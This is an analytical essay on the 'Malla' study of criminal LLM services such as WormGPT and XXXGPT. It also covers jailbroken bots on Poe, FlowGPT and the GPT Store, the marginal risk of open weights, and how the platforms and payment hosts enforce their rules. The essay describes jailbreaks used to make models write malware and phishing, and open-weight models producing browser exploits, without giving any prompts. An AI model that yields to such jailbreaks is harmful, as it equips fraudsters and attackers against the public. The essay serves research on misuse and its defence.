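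### How much harm open weights add

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but this alone doesn't show how much harm follows. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that policy should depend on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their method is to name a specific threat, assess the existing risk and defenses, look for evidence that open models increase that risk, ask how easily defenders could deal with the increase, and state what remains uncertain. When they applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of these steps.

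The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

At first sight, the Malla study supports the defenders of open weights. Only three of the 205 traced applications used open-weight models, and criminals had other options, including a ready-made computer worm that one forum seller offered for $399 and free jailbreaks that worked on GPT-3.5. The study would have missed people running models at home, but even allowing for them, it's hard to argue from these data that open models added much to cybercrime in 2023.

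But the low share of services running on open models also shows how easy closed models were to misuse. The marginal risk of an open model depends on the alternatives, so better safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic make open models more useful to criminals. If providers followed all of the study's advice about filters and retraining, some of the criminals using their models would probably switch to open weights, though we can't estimate how many from the 2023 share.

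The study's tests of actual harm also look somewhat reassuring. None of the services' exploits worked against the software they were meant to attack. People spotted the services' phishing emails more often than older phishing emails, and they recognized 73% of the services' phishing pages, compared with 58% of others. The researchers also looked for the services' output in real attacks and found no match.

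Each of these results has a weakness. A few exploits succeeded against a practice program. Two security professionals reviewed 30 pieces of code that had compiled and evaded antivirus scanners, and judged 26 to be malicious. The phishing test left out sender addresses and links, and participants suspected more than a third of the genuine emails. Most of the services' emails urgently demanded personal information, while most of the other scam emails invited a reply or pointed to an attachment, so the type of scam may explain part of the difference.

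The search for real attacks was the weakest test. For malicious code, Lin and colleagues compared digital fingerprints with those in VirusTotal, a service that records malicious files. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and a language model rarely writes the same program twice, so they would probably have found no match even if criminals were using these services every day. For phishing, they accepted close resemblance as a match, but they had only 71 real emails to compare, in addition to 36,343 web pages.

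All of these results concern models from 2023, and the finding about exploits no longer holds for the best open models. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, to attack Firefox. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, whereas all nine Malla services had failed against a much easier target. This was a controlled test, and a real attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

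Defenders can use the same model to find flaws before attackers do, without asking a provider's permission. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues for openness partly on this ground. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed many people in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was by then about as capable, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little sign that much had changed. After a wave of serious software flaws became public in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it". He now expects an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software.

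A lag of several months helps defenders only if they use it to search for flaws with the best closed models before open ones catch up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to do this. The lag doesn't help against the kind of attack Lee tested, because the published fix reveals the flaw, but getting fixes to users faster would.

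The 2024 argument against restricting open weights was sound on the evidence of the time. It relied on a lack of proof that open models added much risk, and in cybersecurity it is no longer safe to assume that they don't. Evidence of harm in real attacks is still thin. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but such agents can also run on closed models. Proof may come late, because a model on an attacker's own computer leaves no records with a provider. Developers therefore have to test for dangerous abilities before they publish weights, while they can still keep a model behind an API.

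## Poe, FlowGPT and the sites that sold the services

To publish a chatbot on Poe or FlowGPT, a user picks a model from a menu and writes a prompt. The site supplies a chat window and a public page that other users can find by search. It may also pay for the model. When Quora first let Poe's users build bots, it planned to cover all the costs, including model companies' fees, according to TechPlugged's *Poe’s AI chatbot app empowers users to create custom bots*. FlowGPT also recommends applications to its users and lets them tip the makers, according to TechCrunch's *FlowGPT is the wild west of GenAI apps* (2024).

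A platform like Poe sits between the model provider and the user. If Quora, which runs Poe, pays OpenAI, then Quora is OpenAI's customer, and the person who wrote the jailbreak has an account only with Quora. OpenAI can refuse a request that comes through Poe, but it can't ban that person from Poe.

Lin and colleagues found 109 owners behind the 125 projects on Poe and 54 behind the 73 on FlowGPT. The 163 owners averaged about 1.2 projects each, so banning a few prolific accounts would have removed very few of them.

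### How much people used the projects

FlowGPT shows how often people have used each application. The 73 projects averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary applications that the researchers picked from the site's main page. Lin and colleagues see this gap as a sign of how widely people misuse language models.

However, a usage count doesn't show what people asked for. Someone who opens a jailbroken bot to make it swear adds to the count just as someone who wants ransomware does. The paper also gives only averages, so a few very popular bots could account for most of the roughly 774,000 uses (73 × 10,603).

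The researchers' not-safe-for-work filter may have raised the average too, since adult chatbots are very popular on FlowGPT. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, studied 376 chatbots with an adult-content tag in May 2024. These averaged 70,343 conversations, although the sample left out any with fewer than 1,000. One of the four types they identified was the "do-anything-now" bot, named after a well-known jailbreak. *FlowGPT* (2024), a study of 165 chatbots on the site, found that entertainment was the most common use. Many people who used the Malla projects may therefore have wanted a chatbot without rules for reasons unrelated to crime. Checking this would require reading the conversations, and outside researchers can see only those that users publish.

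### XXXGPT's demo and the reports to the platforms

XXXGPT's seller charged $90 a month and put a free demo on Poe called "XXXGPTdemo". Forum sellers call such a sample a "vouch copy", since people who try it can vouch for the product. A working sample is valuable in a market where buyers often pay and receive nothing.

Poe's rules already prohibited illegal activities and security violations, but the demo stayed up the whole time the researchers watched it, from July 2023 to March 2024. Poe could have found it by searching for the name used in the seller's advertisement.

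Lin and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the names of the projects, while FlowGPT had not replied by the time the researchers submitted the paper. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe (70%) and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT (86%) were still available. The researchers don't say whether they gave Poe the name of XXXGPT's demo, so Poe may have ignored a report about it or never received one.

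The researchers found no clear evidence that their reports caused the removals. The report to Poe may have had some effect, since Poe lost a larger share of its projects than FlowGPT did. FlowGPT never replied but still lost 14% of its projects, perhaps because some owners deleted their own. At that rate Poe would have lost 17 projects, but it lost 38. If projects disappeared at the same rate on both sites, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 100. But owners on Poe might delete their bots more often. The researchers could have checked this by tracking ordinary bots on both sites over the same months. Even if every removal on Poe was a response to the report, the site left more than two thirds of the projects up.

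### What the platforms' rules say now

The Malla study suggests that the platforms should "contribute to the disruption of Malla" and criticizes FlowGPT for offering uncensored models without setting or enforcing clear rules. In practice, this means writing rules against criminal applications and removing applications that break those rules.

Both sites now have such rules. Poe's *Usage Guidelines* (2025) prohibit generating malware or phishing attacks and trying to get around the safety protections of Poe or its models. Bots must also follow the policies of the company whose model they use, and Quora can remove bots that don't. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, Poe's terms state that Quora "takes no responsibility for your bots". FlowGPT prohibits encouraging illegal activity and requires makers to label adult content, according to WombaTech's *FlowGPT Review*.

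XXXGPT's demo broke rules Poe already had, so enforcing the rules matters more than how they are worded. The evidence on enforcement is old and mostly poor. In February 2024, a TechCrunch reporter got a FlowGPT application to explain how to sell drugs and rob a bank. Users could report an application to the site's community manager, but turning on the sensitive-content filter made almost no visible difference. Co-founder Jay Dang insisted that FlowGPT was ethical and had policies to reduce risk.

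FlowGPT also has a commercial reason to be lenient. Enterprise DNA's directory entry *FlowGPT* (June 2026) lists uncensored chat among the site's attractions. This seems to refer mainly to role-play, but a prompt that removes a model's limits for role-play may also remove them for malware.

### Misuse in OpenAI's own store

The best later measurement is of OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. OpenAI is both the platform and the model provider. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected data on 755,297 GPTs between March and October 2024 by searching the store for 10,000 common English words. An OpenAI model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested questions against the company's rules. Two of the researchers then read the 3,166 with the highest scores and agreed that 2,051 broke the rules.

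Only 148 of these GPTs concerned malware, so they are not directly comparable to Mallas. Others offered betting tips or pornography. The most used of the 2,051, with about 300,000 interactions, reworded machine-written text to get it past AI detectors.

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI on September 11, 2024. Two weeks later, 1,316 (73%) were gone. Removals had been steady in earlier months and jumped after the report, which is much stronger evidence that reporting led to removals than Lin and colleagues had for Poe. Only five builders recreated a GPT that OpenAI had removed. One replaced "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" within days with a GPT named "Vortex GPT".

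OpenAI was already using automated and human review, yet many of these GPTs had been in the store for months before outsiders reported them. The study suggests that closer review would be practical, since the human reviewers had to read only 0.4% of the GPTs collected. Those reviewers were still necessary. In about a third of the cases the model flagged, they did not all agree that there was a violation, so automatic removal would have deleted some 1,100 GPTs that at least one reviewer would have left up.

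This method finds only GPTs that advertise their purpose. To find the others, Shen and colleagues recommend that store owners ask suspicious GPTs forbidden questions and compare the answers with those of the unmodified model. A GPT that behaves worse than the unmodified model was probably built for misuse.

They also suggest keeping a record of each builder's violations. This would help with builders like the one who published 97 GPTs in four hours, all for evading AI detectors. It would do little about most of the others, since 92% of the builders had made only one GPT that broke the rules.

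### The case for leaving it to model providers

There is a good argument that the duty to prevent misuse should stay with model providers. Of the 198 projects, 196 ran on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so those two companies could have weakened nearly all of them by making their models harder to jailbreak. When a platform deletes a bot, the bot's maker can paste the same prompt into another site. Providers also have more staff and expertise than platforms such as FlowGPT, which had a team of ten in early 2024, according to TechCrunch.

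But a platform has information that a provider may lack. The provider receives a bot's prompt along with the user's question, since the model couldn't follow the prompt otherwise, but the platform also has the bot's title and description, its owner's account and its record of use. The platform can remove one bot without affecting anyone else, whereas OpenAI's retirement of the Davinci models affected everyone using them.

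Most of the Malla projects displayed their prompts publicly. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied applications built on ChatGPT and found that nearly 90% of their prompts were easy to obtain.

For the two projects on Pygmalion-13B, whose weights were already public, FlowGPT was the only company in a position to act.

Providers of closed models could require platforms to police the bots they host as a condition of access. Poe's guidelines already tell bot makers to follow the providers' policies, but a provider would have to check that Poe enforces them. When TechCrunch wrote about FlowGPT, no model company appeared to have penalized the site. Requiring enforcement by contract would make better use of what the provider and the platform can each see than leaving the job to one of them.

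### Shops and payments

Among the services that charged money, XXXGPT sold through Sellix, which provides ready-made online stores. WormGPT and FraudGPT took payments through BTCPay Server, a program for accepting cryptocurrency, and BLACKHATGPT's page was on the web host Netlify. Lin and colleagues criticize Sellix and BTCPay Server for a lack of monitoring and want such hosts to help disrupt sales.

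All four shops except FraudGPT's were still online in June 2024. WormGPT's was online even though its seller had announced that the project was closing because of media pressure, so an open shop doesn't prove that anyone is still supplying the product.

The researchers estimated that WormGPT earned $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023. They counted 27 payments to its Bitcoin address, which they valued at $26,783, and 57 to its Ethereum address, which they valued at $1,542. These values don't match the amounts of cryptocurrency the paper reports, 0.2414 bitcoin and 2.41 ether. A bitcoin traded for roughly $25,000 to $30,000 in those weeks and an ether for roughly $1,550 to $1,900, so the payments were worth only about $10,000 to $12,000.

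The paper's dollar figures are close to the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in October 2023, so the researchers may have added up the coin prices instead of the payments. The lower total also fits WormGPT's price of €109, then worth about $120, since 84 payments at that price come to roughly $10,000. Unless the paper misprints the amounts of cryptocurrency, WormGPT earned much less than the widely quoted figure. The researchers tried to buy the service, so one of the payments may have been theirs.

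Anyone can see these payments, because Bitcoin and Ethereum keep public records of every transaction. The records show addresses and amounts but no names. Police may be able to identify a seller who exchanges the coins for ordinary money, since many exchanges check their customers' identities.

How much a host can see of a shop depends on what the host provides. Sellix hosted XXXGPT's product page and checkout, so it could have read the advertisement and closed the shop. Netlify could have read BLACKHATGPT's page even if it had no part in the payments.

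BTCPay Server is harder to monitor because it is free software that sellers can install on their own computers, and payments go straight to the seller's wallet. The developers don't run the server or need to know the shop exists, so asking them to monitor sellers makes little sense.

But WormGPT and FraudGPT don't seem to have run their own servers. Both shop addresses that Lin and colleagues list are on a server at the domain of Voltage, a company that hosts Bitcoin software for customers. Voltage could probably have closed both shops. The sellers could then have installed BTCPay Server themselves, but they would still have needed a web address and probably a rented server. The companies that supply those can also act on a complaint.

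Closing shops works whatever model the seller uses, unlike anything a model provider can do. It could hurt a service like FreedomGPT, whose open-weight model nobody can withdraw. It would not affect the free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, which made up most of the Mallas.
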